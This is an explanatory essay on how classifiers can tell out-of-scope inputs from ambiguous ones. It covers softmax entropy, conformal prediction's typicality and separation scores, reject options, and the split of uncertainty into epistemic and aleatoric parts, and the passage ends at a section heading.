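# Telling out-of-scope inputs apart from ambiguous ones in model uncertainty

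## Two reasons a model can be unsure

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a digit reader takes an image of a handwritten character and returns a label from 0 to 9. Developers train it on images whose labels they know. Once trained, it returns a label for any image, even if no label on the list is right. Researchers who study uncertainty in machine learning try to measure how much to trust each answer.

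A model that reads digits can be unsure about a smudged figure that could be a 4 or a 9. This is an ambiguous input, meaning one of a familiar kind that fits two or more answers about equally well. The model can also be unsure about a handwritten letter y. This is an out-of-scope input, meaning one that is unlike the data the model learned from and for which all of the model's possible answers may be wrong.

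These two cases call for different responses. The smudge is almost certainly a digit, so the model should return the short list, 4 or 9, or ask for more detail. A sharper scan or the town name on the line above might settle which digit it is. If the model returns the same list for the letter, a clerk will pick one of the two digits and be wrong. A sharper scan wouldn't help, because the image would still show a y. For the letter, the model should decline to answer and pass the image to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can abstain in this way.

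The longer-term remedies also differ. If letters keep turning up, developers can collect labelled letters and retrain the model, but training on more 4s and 9s will not make the smudge legible. Confusing the two cases therefore wastes effort. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes two tasks where this happens. A team choosing which new examples to pay annotators to label wants to avoid familiar images that are merely ambiguous. Such images also cause false alarms when the team is trying to detect out-of-scope inputs.

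### What softmax probabilities leave out

Most neural classifiers produce their answer through the softmax function. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for every label. The softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For a label k with raw score z_k, out of K labels:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The division forces the outputs to sum to one. This is appropriate when the labels cover every possibility, as the ten digits do when the image shows a digit. When the image shows the letter y, none of the labels is correct. The output has no entry for the probability of "none of these", so the formula distributes that probability among the digits.

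Softmax discards information about how high the raw scores are, even in a classifier with only two labels, 4 and 9. Raw scores of 6 and 6 give the softmax vector (0.5, 0.5), and so do scores of −2 and −2, because only the difference between the scores affects the result. A smudged digit with clear features of both a 4 and a 9 might produce the high scores, and a letter with little of either might produce the low ones, but the user would see 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

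Entropy condenses such a vector into one number. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, presents it as a basic measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the formula is

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

The softmax vector (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 1 bit, and (0.9, 0.1) has about 0.47 bits. A digit classifier's entropy is highest, at about 3.32 bits, when all ten digits are equally probable. Entropy depends only on the softmax vector, so it can't be used to distinguish a smudged digit from a letter when both produce the same vector.

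An out-of-scope input need not produce an even split between classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model that has learned only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog a truck if some of the dog's features happen to match those that separate trucks from cars. The model's training did not reward it for learning what distinguishes dogs from vehicles. Similarly, in an interactive demonstration by Google's PAIR research group, the classifier labels anything a visitor draws as a number.

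Mukhoti and colleagues ran an experiment close to the smudge-and-letter comparison. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added ambiguous digits with several plausible labels. For out-of-scope inputs, they used pictures of clothing. High softmax entropy distinguished the ambiguous digits from the clear ones quite well. For the clothing, entropy was arbitrary, and different networks trained on the same data could give the same picture a low value, a high one or anything in between. Entropy therefore could not be used to tell whether an image was a digit.

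Such comparisons often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose an operator flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the power, the share of out-of-scope inputs correctly flagged, and the false-alarm rate, the share of in-scope inputs flagged by mistake. The curve plots power against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random out-of-scope input has higher uncertainty than a random in-scope one (ties count half), so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

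Li and colleagues used this measure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many of which show more than one of the listed objects and so are in scope but ambiguous. Scores based on the softmax or the raw scores separated these photographs from photographs of unlisted objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a broader comparison of 14 image classifiers, they set the threshold so that 95% of in-scope images passed, and on average more than 60% of the out-of-scope images passed too. This test included the raw scores, so keeping their overall level, which the softmax discards, did not solve the problem.

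One response is to measure familiarity separately. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, cross a model's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, with an estimate of how poorly the training data represent the input. Their illustrations come from pictures of animals in unusual styles:

| | Well represented in training data | Poorly represented |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | an ordinary golden retriever | a toy hog |
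| Low confidence | a hog that is also a comic-book picture | an origami hog |

The comic-book hog resembles the smudge, and either picture in the right-hand column could stand for the letter. The scheme also counts rare but legitimate inputs as poorly represented, so a poorly represented input is not always out of scope. Still, the extra axis adds information beyond confidence, because at the same level of confidence, predictions were less accurate for poorly represented inputs than for well represented ones.

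### Comparing an input with earlier data

A standard way to test whether a new image resembles earlier digits at all is to compare them using a p-value. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some assumption is true. Here the assumption is that the new image comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and "extreme" means strange by some chosen measure.

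*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) defines the p-value as the share of all examples, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. If there are 999 old digits and 11 of them are at least as strange as the new image, the p-value is 12/1000, or 0.012. With this many examples it can never fall below 1/1000, because the count always includes the new image. A small p-value is evidence against the assumption of a common source, but it is not the probability that the image shows a digit.

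The count is meaningful only if old and new examples are comparable. The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (IID), which means that every example is a separate draw from the same source. A weaker assumption, exchangeability, is enough. It means that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Envelopes that a clerk pulls at random from a sack, without putting any back, are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains. Under exchangeability, the newest example is no more likely than any other to be among the strangest, so its p-value will be 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. The assumption fails if the sack starts to fill halfway through the week with mail from a country where people write their 1s and 7s differently.

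A network usually fits its own training images closely, so those images can look less unusual to it than new images from the same source. Practitioners therefore often compare new inputs with calibration data, which are labelled examples held back from training. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) suggest holding back a moderate number, such as 500, because softmax outputs come with no guarantee of their own and may reflect overfitting.

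### Ambiguity and distance in pattern recognition

Pattern recognition researchers saw the need for two kinds of caution decades before modern neural networks. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analysed a rule that rejects an input if the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c. Answering with a label of probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering is better only when p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system answers when p exceeds 0.8. It rejects an input whose two possible labels each have probability 0.5, whatever the reason for the even split. Dalitz notes in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (2009) that Chow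 assumed all the classes and their probabilities were known. Under that assumption, ambiguity is the only possible reason to reject. Dubuisson and Masson dropped the assumption in 1993. They called Chow's kind of rejection the ambiguity reject and added a distance reject for inputs too far from the training examples of every known class.

The distance reject needs a measure that does not have to sum to one across the labels. According to Dalitz, Dubuisson and Masson used the average distance from the input to its nearest training examples. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) describes another version of Dubuisson and Masson's reject, which sets a threshold on the density of training data from all classes combined around the input. Dalitz illustrates the need for such a measure with a broken symbol in a Greek chant book from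 1847. A program that cuts the page into characters may treat each fragment as a whole symbol, and the fragment's probabilities will sum to one over the real symbols even though it is none of them.

Dalitz objects to adding an eleventh label, "not a digit", because nobody knows the distribution of the unknown class, so no training set can represent it. Li and colleagues later tried such a label on a small scale, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble the cups, but the network did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the keyboards and porcupines.

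Later work kept the two kinds of rejection but changed some of the names. Le Capitaine and Frélicot give an outlier no label and an ambiguous input several labels. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues find the same pattern in conformal prediction, a method that keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error level, so that it misses the true label no more often than that level. Hendrickx and colleagues use "novelty" for what Dubuisson and Masson called distance. They also extend "ambiguity" to errors caused by a model of the wrong form, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes that a curve would separate cleanly. An input near such a boundary may fit only one answer, and a better model would classify it easily, so it is not ambiguous in the way the smudged digit is.

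### Three positions

Three positions now compete over how to draw the distinction.

- A proposal from the algorithmic theory of randomness tests each label for its fit with past data and reports two numbers, typicality (how well the best label fits) and separation (how firmly the runner-up is ruled out).
- The more common view in machine learning divides uncertainty by its origin, into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcome itself, given the input.
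- A more sceptical view holds that neither division fits every purpose.

They differ on what theory can guarantee about a report that an input is out of scope, how much such a report depends on the chosen measure of strangeness, and what the experiments have found.

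## The view that each label should be tested for fit with the training data

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders argued in 1999 that a classifier should test each label separately. For each possible label, their method adds the new input with that label to the training data and measures how well the pair fits with the rest. Unlike softmax outputs, the results need not sum to one. All ten digits can fail for the letter y, while both 4 and 9 can pass for the smudge.

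### Typical sequences

The idea goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who gave probability theory its axioms and later supervised Vovk. In the 1960s, Kolmogorov tried to define when a single finite sequence looks like the result of independent repetitions of one experiment. Probability alone does not settle this, because a run of 100 heads is exactly as probable as any other particular sequence of 100 fair tosses, yet anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin was biased.

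Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives a less obvious example, which he credits to Leonid Levin. A ruling party wins just over 99% of the vote in 30 consecutive elections. In each even-numbered election *n*, the third decimal of its share matches the *n*th digit of π. If the third decimals were fair random digits, those 15 matches would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. But the party can reply that any sequence has some improbable feature if a critic looks for one afterwards.

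Kolmogorov's answer was to count only regularities that have a short description. There are few short descriptions, so a sceptic can bet on all of them before the elections and still come out ahead. A short program generates the digits of π, so the election results count as atypical. Vovk (2025) recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* that Kolmogorov defined a typical sequence as one of maximal complexity within a finite set of sequences, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence.

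In machine learning, a typical sequence is one that resembles IID data from an unknown source. A sequence that only repeats one example is typical, because a source that always produces that example would generate it every time. The strict alternation 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on is atypical, because independent draws would sometimes repeat a digit. Alan Hutchinson discusses both cases in a comment published with *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007).

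### Randomness tests and the universal test

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf restated Kolmogorov's definition in terms of p-values. Gammerman and Vovk adapt his version to labelled examples. A randomness test is a function t that assigns every data sequence z a number between 0 and 1, with low numbers for atypical sequences. It must meet two conditions.

1. Validity: for every error level ε between 0 and 1, every length n and every source P, if the n examples are independent draws from P, then the probability that t(z) ≤ ε is at most ε.
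2. Upper semicomputability: a computer program can approach t(z) from above, with estimates that only ever go down.

The validity condition implies that if a value is 1% or less, either the data were not drawn independently from one source or an event with a probability of at most 1% has happened. The condition covers every possible source because in practice nobody knows the real one.

The second condition allows the program to run forever and lower its estimate whenever it finds a new pattern. If the true value is below 1%, its estimate will eventually fall below 1%. If the true value is higher, a later drop can't be ruled out, however long the program runs. This kind of test can therefore establish that a sequence is atypical, but not that it is typical.

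Martin-Löf proved that one test, called the universal test, is the smallest of all up to a constant factor. One way to build it is to list every valid test that a program can carry out, multiply the result of the k-th test by 2^k, and take the smallest product. The k-th product is at most ε with probability at most ε/2^k. These probabilities add up to at most ε, so the combined test is still valid. Its result is at most 2^k times that of the k-th test, so it detects almost anything that any single test detects.

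A sequence's randomness level is the value that the universal test assigns to it. Its randomness deficiency is minus the binary logarithm of that level, so a level of 1/1024 is a deficiency of 10 bits. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999), in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, describe the deficiency as the amount of unusual features in the data. Each extra bit halves the maximum probability of getting a sequence that unusual from any IID source.

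No computer can calculate the universal test exactly, because that would require knowing that no program on an infinite list will ever lower its value further. Hutchinson wondered whether some learning problems might be simple enough to have a computable universal test. Gammerman and Vovk replied that this was unlikely except in uninteresting cases, because for any computable test it is usually easy to find another that is much more powerful on some data.

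The constant factor is a further obstacle because it depends on the order of the list, which is arbitrary. Kolmogorov guessed that for natural choices the uncertainty would be in the hundreds of bits. Vovk points out that even 100 bits would change the corresponding p-value by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. So the universal test is useful only as a model for practical methods to imitate.

### Ideal prediction

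Vovk and colleagues note that if an oracle could supply randomness levels, prediction would become trivial for anyone who accepts the IID assumption. A digit reader with l labelled training images and one new image would use the following procedure.

1. Attach the label 0 to the new image and add the pair to the end of the training data. Do the same separately with each of the labels 1 to 9. This gives ten completed sequences, which differ only in the last label.
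2. Get the randomness level of each completed sequence.
3. Predict the label whose sequence has the highest level.
4. Report that highest level as the typicality of the input.
5. Report one minus the second-highest level as the separation.

The originators call typicality "credibility" and separation "confidence". For a while they also used "typical" in place of "random", but they dropped it because the noun "typicalness" was awkward. Vovk has since returned to it.

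High separation supports the prediction because the prediction can then be wrong only if something rare has happened. If the separation is at least 99% and the prediction is wrong, the true label is one of the rejected ones, so the true sequence has a randomness level of 1% or less. Such sequences have a total probability of at most 1% under any IID source.

This argument assumes that the new image came from the same source as the training images and that its true label is on the list. Neither is true of a letter, so high separation does not support labeling a y as a 4. Typicality is meant to expose such cases. Vovk and colleagues interpret low typicality as a sign that the training set is non-random or that the new input is not representative of it, as when a letter appears after training on digits.

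Vovk distinguishes "prediction proper" from anomaly detection. In prediction proper, the sequence with the true label looks IID, and the prediction is firm if the sequences with false labels do not. In anomaly detection, even the sequence with the true label does not look IID, and the sequences with false labels will probably look atypical too.

### Strangeness scores and label p-values

The practical version replaces the universal test with a single test that a computer can finish. This test is based on a strangeness score α, called a nonconformity score in the literature, which measures how badly each example fits the rest of the set. Almost any formula will do, provided that the order of the examples doesn't affect their scores, so that swapping two examples in the list swaps their scores and leaves the others unchanged.

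To test the label Y, the method adds the new input with that label to the l training examples and computes all l + 1 scores. The label p-value is the share of scores at least as large as that of the new example:

p_Y = (number of i from 1 to l + 1 with α_i ≥ α_{l+1}) / (l + 1)

This is the p-value of the previous section, computed once for each label. If the data are exchangeable and Y is the true label, the new example is equally likely to have any rank. The formula therefore meets the validity condition, and the label p-value can replace the randomness level. Typicality is the largest label p-value, and separation is one minus the second largest.

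The early papers took their scores from the support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary between two classes with the widest possible margin. Training gives each example a weight, which is zero for examples well inside their own class and positive for the few that determine the boundary, called support vectors. A large weight marks an example that is hard to reconcile with the others, so the weight can serve as a strangeness score. If someone labels a clear 6 as a 4, the boundary has to bend around that image, and the image gets a large weight.

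The method's forerunner, *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), dates from 1998 and also used the support vector machine. According to Vovk, it scored every support vector 1 and every other example 0. The 1999 papers ranked the weights, which allows much finer distinctions.

Gammerman and Vovk also describe a nearest-neighbour score, which divides an example's distance to the nearest example with the same label by its distance to the nearest example with a different label. A 6 surrounded by other 6s gets a low score, and an image labelled 4 that lies among 6s gets a high one. The choice of score strongly affects what low typicality means. Sally McClean, another commentator on the paper, asked for a more principled way to design strangeness scores. Gammerman and Vovk conceded that getting informative results had so far been largely an art.

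The original procedure was slow because it retrained the machine for every label of every new image. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk estimated in *Computationally Efficient Transductive Machines* (2000) that testing ten possible labels for each of 2,007 digits would take about a month. They reduced the work by training a limited number of machines in advance. A later shortcut trains one model on part of the data and ranks each new score against the scores of calibration examples held back from training. Gammerman and Vovk warn that this can make the predictions somewhat less informative, because no example serves for both training and calibration. Harris Papadopoulos, who had tested the shortcut with four learning methods, reported in the same discussion that the loss was very small and disappeared on very large data sets.

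### How to read the two numbers

The following label p-values are invented, but they show the pattern that the method should produce for a digit reader with 999 training images.

| Image | Largest p-value (typicality) | Second-largest p-value | Separation | Gap between the two p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 4 | 0.700 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.698 |
| A smudge, 4 or 9 | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.040 |
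| The letter y | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.001 |

The clear 4 has high typicality and high separation, so the system can answer. The smudge has high typicality and low separation because it looks like an ordinary digit, but two labels fit it. The letter has low typicality because no label fits it, and high separation because that includes the runner-up.

The remaining combination, low typicality with low separation, is nearly impossible. The second-largest p-value can't exceed the largest, so separation is always at least one minus typicality. An input with a typicality of 0.05 or less, for instance, must have a separation of 0.95 or more. Both can be low only if the cut-off for low typicality is higher than the p-value at which other labels are rejected. Saunders and colleagues give 10% as an example of a low best p-value and 5% as the level at which other labels count as rejected. An input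 whose two best p-values are 8% and 7% is then low on both counts, because it is somewhat strange and two labels fit it about equally badly.

A system must check typicality first because the letter's separation of 0.997 is almost the same as the clear 4's. If it checked only separation, it would accept both images and read the y as a 4. Once at least one label is known to fit, separation can distinguish a clear digit from an ambiguous one. Gammerman and Vovk advise trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, with 5% as an example of a minimum credibility.

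Alexey Chervonenkis, a founder of statistical learning theory, suggested in the same discussion that confidence should be the gap between the two largest p-values. His example was a misread postal digit with a reported confidence of almost 99%. The gap for that digit was tiny, which would have been a better warning. But the gap is small both for the smudge, where the two p-values are high, and for the letter, where they are low. A system that used only the gap could therefore detect that it should not answer, but not whether to return a short list or pass the image to a person.

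Gammerman and Vovk replied that the gap and credibility together give the same information as confidence and credibility, and that the choice between the two pairs is a matter of taste. This is correct, since subtracting the gap from the largest p-value gives the second largest. It also means that the gap has to be used together with a measure of typicality. Saunders and colleagues had already tried the gap as a rule for rejecting difficult digits, along with confidence alone, credibility alone, and the product of confidence and credibility. They compared the rules by the error rate on the remaining digits, which tests whether a rule identifies unreliable answers but not whether it distinguishes the reasons they are unreliable.

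David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University, objected that the reported confidence is too high when there are many labels. He argued that if all the p-values are about equal, confidence should be close to one divided by the number of labels. Gammerman and Vovk replied that this treats p-values as probabilities, which must sum to one, while p-values need not. This is an advantage for out-of-scope inputs, because dividing each p-value by the total would give ten probabilities of 0.1 whether the ten labels all had p-values of 0.002 or all had p-values of 0.5. Still, users can easily misunderstand the word "confidence", as Dowe's objection shows, since a confidence of 99.8% in this sense is compatible with ten equally bad labels.

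Low separation can also have more than one cause. Saunders and colleagues attribute it to noise, which can make a wrong label look acceptable alongside the right one. But a crude strangeness score or a small training set can have the same effect, because the test then lacks the power to reject wrong labels. Better training could raise the separation in that case, but not in the case of the smudge.

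### The digit experiments

The first published results came from handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service. In the 1999 paper *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, which worked out the method for support vector machines, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk trained a classifier to separate 8s from all other digits. The training set had 500 digits, 49 of them 8s. Of 100 test digits, the classifier and a standard support vector machine misclassified the same three, all of them 8s.

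| Misread digit | Separation | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 95% | 4.6% |
| Second 8 | 96% | 4.5% |
| Third 8 | 99% | 0.8% |

Saunders and colleagues concluded that for these digits the data were not good enough to support a prediction. They proposed using credibility as a filter, with a higher threshold where mistakes are more serious. The high separation values add little information, because typicalities this low guarantee separation of at least 95.4%, 95.5% and 99.2%, and the reported figures are only slightly above these minimums.

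The table has no typicality values for the 97 correct predictions, so a reader cannot tell how many of them a threshold of 5% would also have rejected. If the data are IID, up to five digits in 100 will on average have a typicality of 5% or less, and three such digits are well within that number. All three were also real 8s, so a system that reported them as out of scope would have raised three false alarms.

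A companion experiment by Vovk and colleagues gives some idea of the missing values. They trained a classifier on 400 images to tell 2s from 7s and tested it on 100 more. Typicality was 1, the maximum, for 90 of the test images. It averaged 0.063 for the other ten, even though every test image was a 2 or a 7. The values split this way because a support vector machine gives most examples a weight of zero. If the new image also has a weight of zero, every example is at least as strange as it is, and the p-value is 1.

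This also explains why Saunders and colleagues, in the other 1999 paper, describe a digit with a hypothetical credibility of 30% as strange under every label. The description would otherwise be odd, because when scores rarely tie, nearly a third of ordinary inputs have a true-label p-value that low.

In 2007 Gammerman and Vovk published results for the full postal collection, with 7,291 training digits and all ten labels. They list three selected test digits.

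| True digit | Prediction | Separation | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 99.89% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 98.93% | 1.43% |
| 9 | 9 | 99.73% | 100% |

The middle row is the digit that Chervonenkis picked out. The predicted label, 4, had the largest p-value, at 1.43%, followed by 2 at 1.07%. The true label, 6, had a p-value of only 0.38%, and just two of the ten labels had smaller ones. At an error level of 5%, every label fails. Gammerman and Vovk suggest that the wrong labels may look strange because the image itself is strange, perhaps very different from everything in the training set.

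If the ten p-values in that row were rescaled to sum to one, the 4 would get about 21% and the 2 about 16%. A reader would then think the image could be any of several digits, as with a smudge. From the raw values, the reader can tell that no label fits well.

This table includes two correct predictions, both with a typicality of 100%, but two selected examples can't show how typicality is distributed across the 2,007 test digits. The 2000 paper by Saunders and colleagues covers the whole test set and reports that credibility was low for most errors, but its charts again leave out the correct predictions.

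None of these experiments included an input that wasn't a digit. The inputs with low typicality were badly or unusually written digits, and Saunders and colleagues say that in their tests such a case would be a "disfigured digit". Gammerman and Vovk write that a letter would receive very low credibility, but that an unusually written digit would also have low credibility. The results therefore support using typicality as a warning of likely error, but they do not show that it can separate letters from untidy digits.

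### Empty prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns the same results into a set of labels, keeping every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error level ε. As ε rises, labels drop out of the set. Separation is one minus the ε at which the second-to-last label drops out, and typicality is the ε at which the last one does.

Gammerman and Vovk illustrate this with a hospital patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. Dyspepsia had a p-value of 80.56%, cholecystitis (inflammation of the gall bladder) had 5.72%, and the next three had between 1.23% and 2.83%. At an error level of 1%, the prediction set contains five diagnoses. At 5% it contains dyspepsia and cholecystitis, and at 10% only dyspepsia, which was correct. Typicality is 80.56% and separation is 94.28%, so this is a familiar kind of case with one leading diagnosis and a weak rival.

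If every p-value is at or below ε, the set is empty. Gammerman and Vovk call this a warning that the input is unusual, since it happens exactly when typicality is ε or less. For the misread 6, the set is empty at an error level of 5%. At 1% it contains 4 and 2, so a user who saw only that set might think the image was ambiguous. For this reason, Gammerman and Vovk advise against relying on a single error level. Users who know the typicality don't need to search for the level at which the set becomes empty.

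In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2008) consider a problem with two labels, where the prediction set can contain either label alone, both or neither. A set with both is certain to be right but gives the user no information, and an empty set is certain to be wrong. This holds only for in-scope inputs. If a digit classifier receives a letter, even the set of all ten digits is wrong, and only the empty set is correct.

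Empty sets also occur for ordinary inputs. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues restate that a smoothed conformal predictor, which breaks ties between scores at random, misses the true label with probability exactly equal to its error level ε. A very accurate digit reader set to an error level of 5% must therefore miss on 5% of digits. If it almost always ranks the right label first, most of those misses are empty sets. Gammerman and Vovk ran a predictor through all 9,298 postal digits at a fixed error level of 2.5%, adding each digit to the training data after predicting it. Late in the run, the predictor stopped returning sets with several labels and began to return occasional empty ones. These empty sets were false alarms, because all the images were digits.

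A more recent system shows how a summary of the set can blur the distinction. Prom, which *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes, monitors models that analyse and optimise computer programs. It uses the p-value of the predicted label as its credibility score. Its confidence score depends only on x, the number of labels in the prediction set:

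f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)² / (2c²)), with c = 3 by default

A set with one label scores 1. An empty set and a set with two labels both score about 0.95, because each is one label away from the ideal. Distinguishing an input that fits no label from one that fits two therefore requires the credibility score.

### The typicality principle

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science*, argue for the same kind of reasoning well beyond classification. They propose that a hypothesis is unwarranted if the observed data are sufficiently atypical under it. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a theory but never verify it, so a hypothesis that fits the data only survives for now. The semicomputable tests have the same asymmetry, since they can show that a sequence is atypical but never that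 it is typical.

The principle competes with the law of likelihood, which says that data support whichever hypothesis gives them the higher probability. Jiang and colleagues object that the best of several hypotheses may still describe the data poorly. Suppose a statistician estimates the mean of some measurements, assuming that they come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If every measurement is exactly 0, the best estimate is 0. Widely scattered measurements that average 0 would give the same estimate. Comparing possible means does not reveal that the constant measurements look nothing like a sample from any of these distributions. A softmax classifier trained on digits has the same weakness when it picks the best digit for a letter.

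Two of their formal requirements closely match the method of Vovk and colleagues. The first is calibration, which means that if a hypothesis is true, the probability that its typicality is α or below is at most α. This is the validity condition for a randomness test. The second is that a hypothesis covering several possibilities, such as "the image is one of the ten digits", should be rejected only if every possibility it covers is rejected. Its typicality is therefore that of its most typical possibility. The largest label p-value follows this rule, which is a reason to use the maximum rather than, for example, the average over the labels.

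Jiang and colleagues assume that the statistician has no prior information about which hypothesis is true. With a well-founded prior distribution, Bayes's theorem could instead give a probability that the hypothesis holds. Applying it to out-of-scope inputs would require knowing how often they occur and what they look like, and developers rarely know either. Dalitz raised the same objection to an eleventh label for everything that is not a digit.

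Testing without such knowledge gives a less specific conclusion. The hypothesis being tested is that the training examples are IID, the new image comes from the same source, and its true label is on the list. Low typicality is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false or that a rare event has occurred. The second and third are false for a letter, but all three may be true for an oddly written 6.

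## The view that uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric

Most machine learning researchers sort uncertainty by its source instead of testing each label for fit. Uncertainty about a smudged digit is aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice, if half the people who write that shape mean a 4 and half mean a 9. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from what the model has not learned. A digit reader trained on only 20 images may be unsure about a clear 4, and more images would fix that.

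The argument for this division starts from the fact that more labelled data reduces only the epistemic part. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argue on these grounds that a system must identify the source of its uncertainty to respond well to it.

The division also suggests a way to measure both parts. Many different models usually fit the same training data, so a learner can keep several and compare their predictions for a new input. The models agree when the data determine the prediction, even if that prediction gives a 4 and a 9 equal probability. Otherwise they differ, and the size of their differences shows how much there is still to learn.

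Bayesian statistics gives this idea a firm basis. The learner starts with a prior distribution over the model's parameters w. Bayes's theorem turns it into a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to parameters that fit the training data D. The prediction for an input x is the average over all the models, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Gillis and Trappenberg explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that the posterior narrows as data accumulate, and that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data.

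### Splitting entropy into two parts

The standard formula appears in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). It uses the mutual information between the label Y and the identity W of the correct model, meaning the average number of bits by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other.

Suppose the learner keeps M equally weighted models, called members. Member m gives the probabilities p_m, and the average of all the members is p̄. Before anyone knows which member is correct, the entropy of the label is H(p̄). Once someone knows that it is member m, the entropy is H(p_m), which averages (1/M) Σ H(p_m) over the members. The difference is the mutual information I(Y; W), so

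H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I(Y; W)

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls the first term aleatoric because fixing a single model essentially removes doubt about which model is right. Any entropy left in that model's prediction must then be aleatoric, at least by that model's estimate. Since nobody knows which model to fix, the formula averages this entropy over the possible models.

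Writing out the entropies shows what the epistemic term measures:

I(Y; W) = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂(p_mk / p̄_k)

This is the average divergence of the members from their mean. It is never negative, and is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It can't exceed the total entropy, because the aleatoric term can't be negative.

Three cases with two members and two labels, 4 and 9, show how the split behaves.

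| Predictions of the two members | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first row is the smudge. Both members give even odds, so knowing which one is correct would not help anyone guess the digit.

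The second row shows the letter y when the method works. One member is certain it is a 4, perhaps because of the open top, and the other is certain it is a 9, perhaps because of the tail. Learning which member is correct would settle the label, so the mutual information is one bit. The averaged prediction is the same as for the smudge, so a user needs some measure of the spread between members to tell the two inputs apart, as Malinin and Gales point out.

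The input in the third row is also the letter y, but both members extrapolate to a 4. The total uncertainty is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. All of it counts as aleatoric, and the system treats the y as a clear 4. Adding a few members that disagree would hardly change this. If 99 members out of 100 gave (1, 0) and one gave (0, 1), the average would again be (0.99, 0.01), and the epistemic part could not exceed 0.08 bits. An out-of-scope input with a confident averaged prediction will always have a low epistemic estimate.

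An input can also have both high epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates a case in which the models disagree on whether the aleatoric uncertainty is large or small. If one member predicts (0.5, 0.5) and the other (1, 0), the total uncertainty is 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 are aleatoric and 0.31 epistemic. Typicality and separation almost rule out this combination.

For numerical predictions, researchers usually split the variance instead. If one model predicts a delivery time of 10 minutes and another 14, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric part is the average variance, 9, and the epistemic part is the variance of the two means, 4.

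Mutual information can be small even when the members favour different labels, if each member is unsure. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give only 0.03 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question more broadly whether these entropies are suitable measures. Gillis and Trappenberg review alternatives that compare the members in pairs. One of these, the pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence, is more sensitive to disagreement but becomes infinite for the second row of the table. None of these alternatives helps with the third row, because every measure of disagreement is zero when the members agree.

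### Where the many models come from

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so practical methods approximate it with a manageable set of models. Gillis and Trappenberg compare the main methods.

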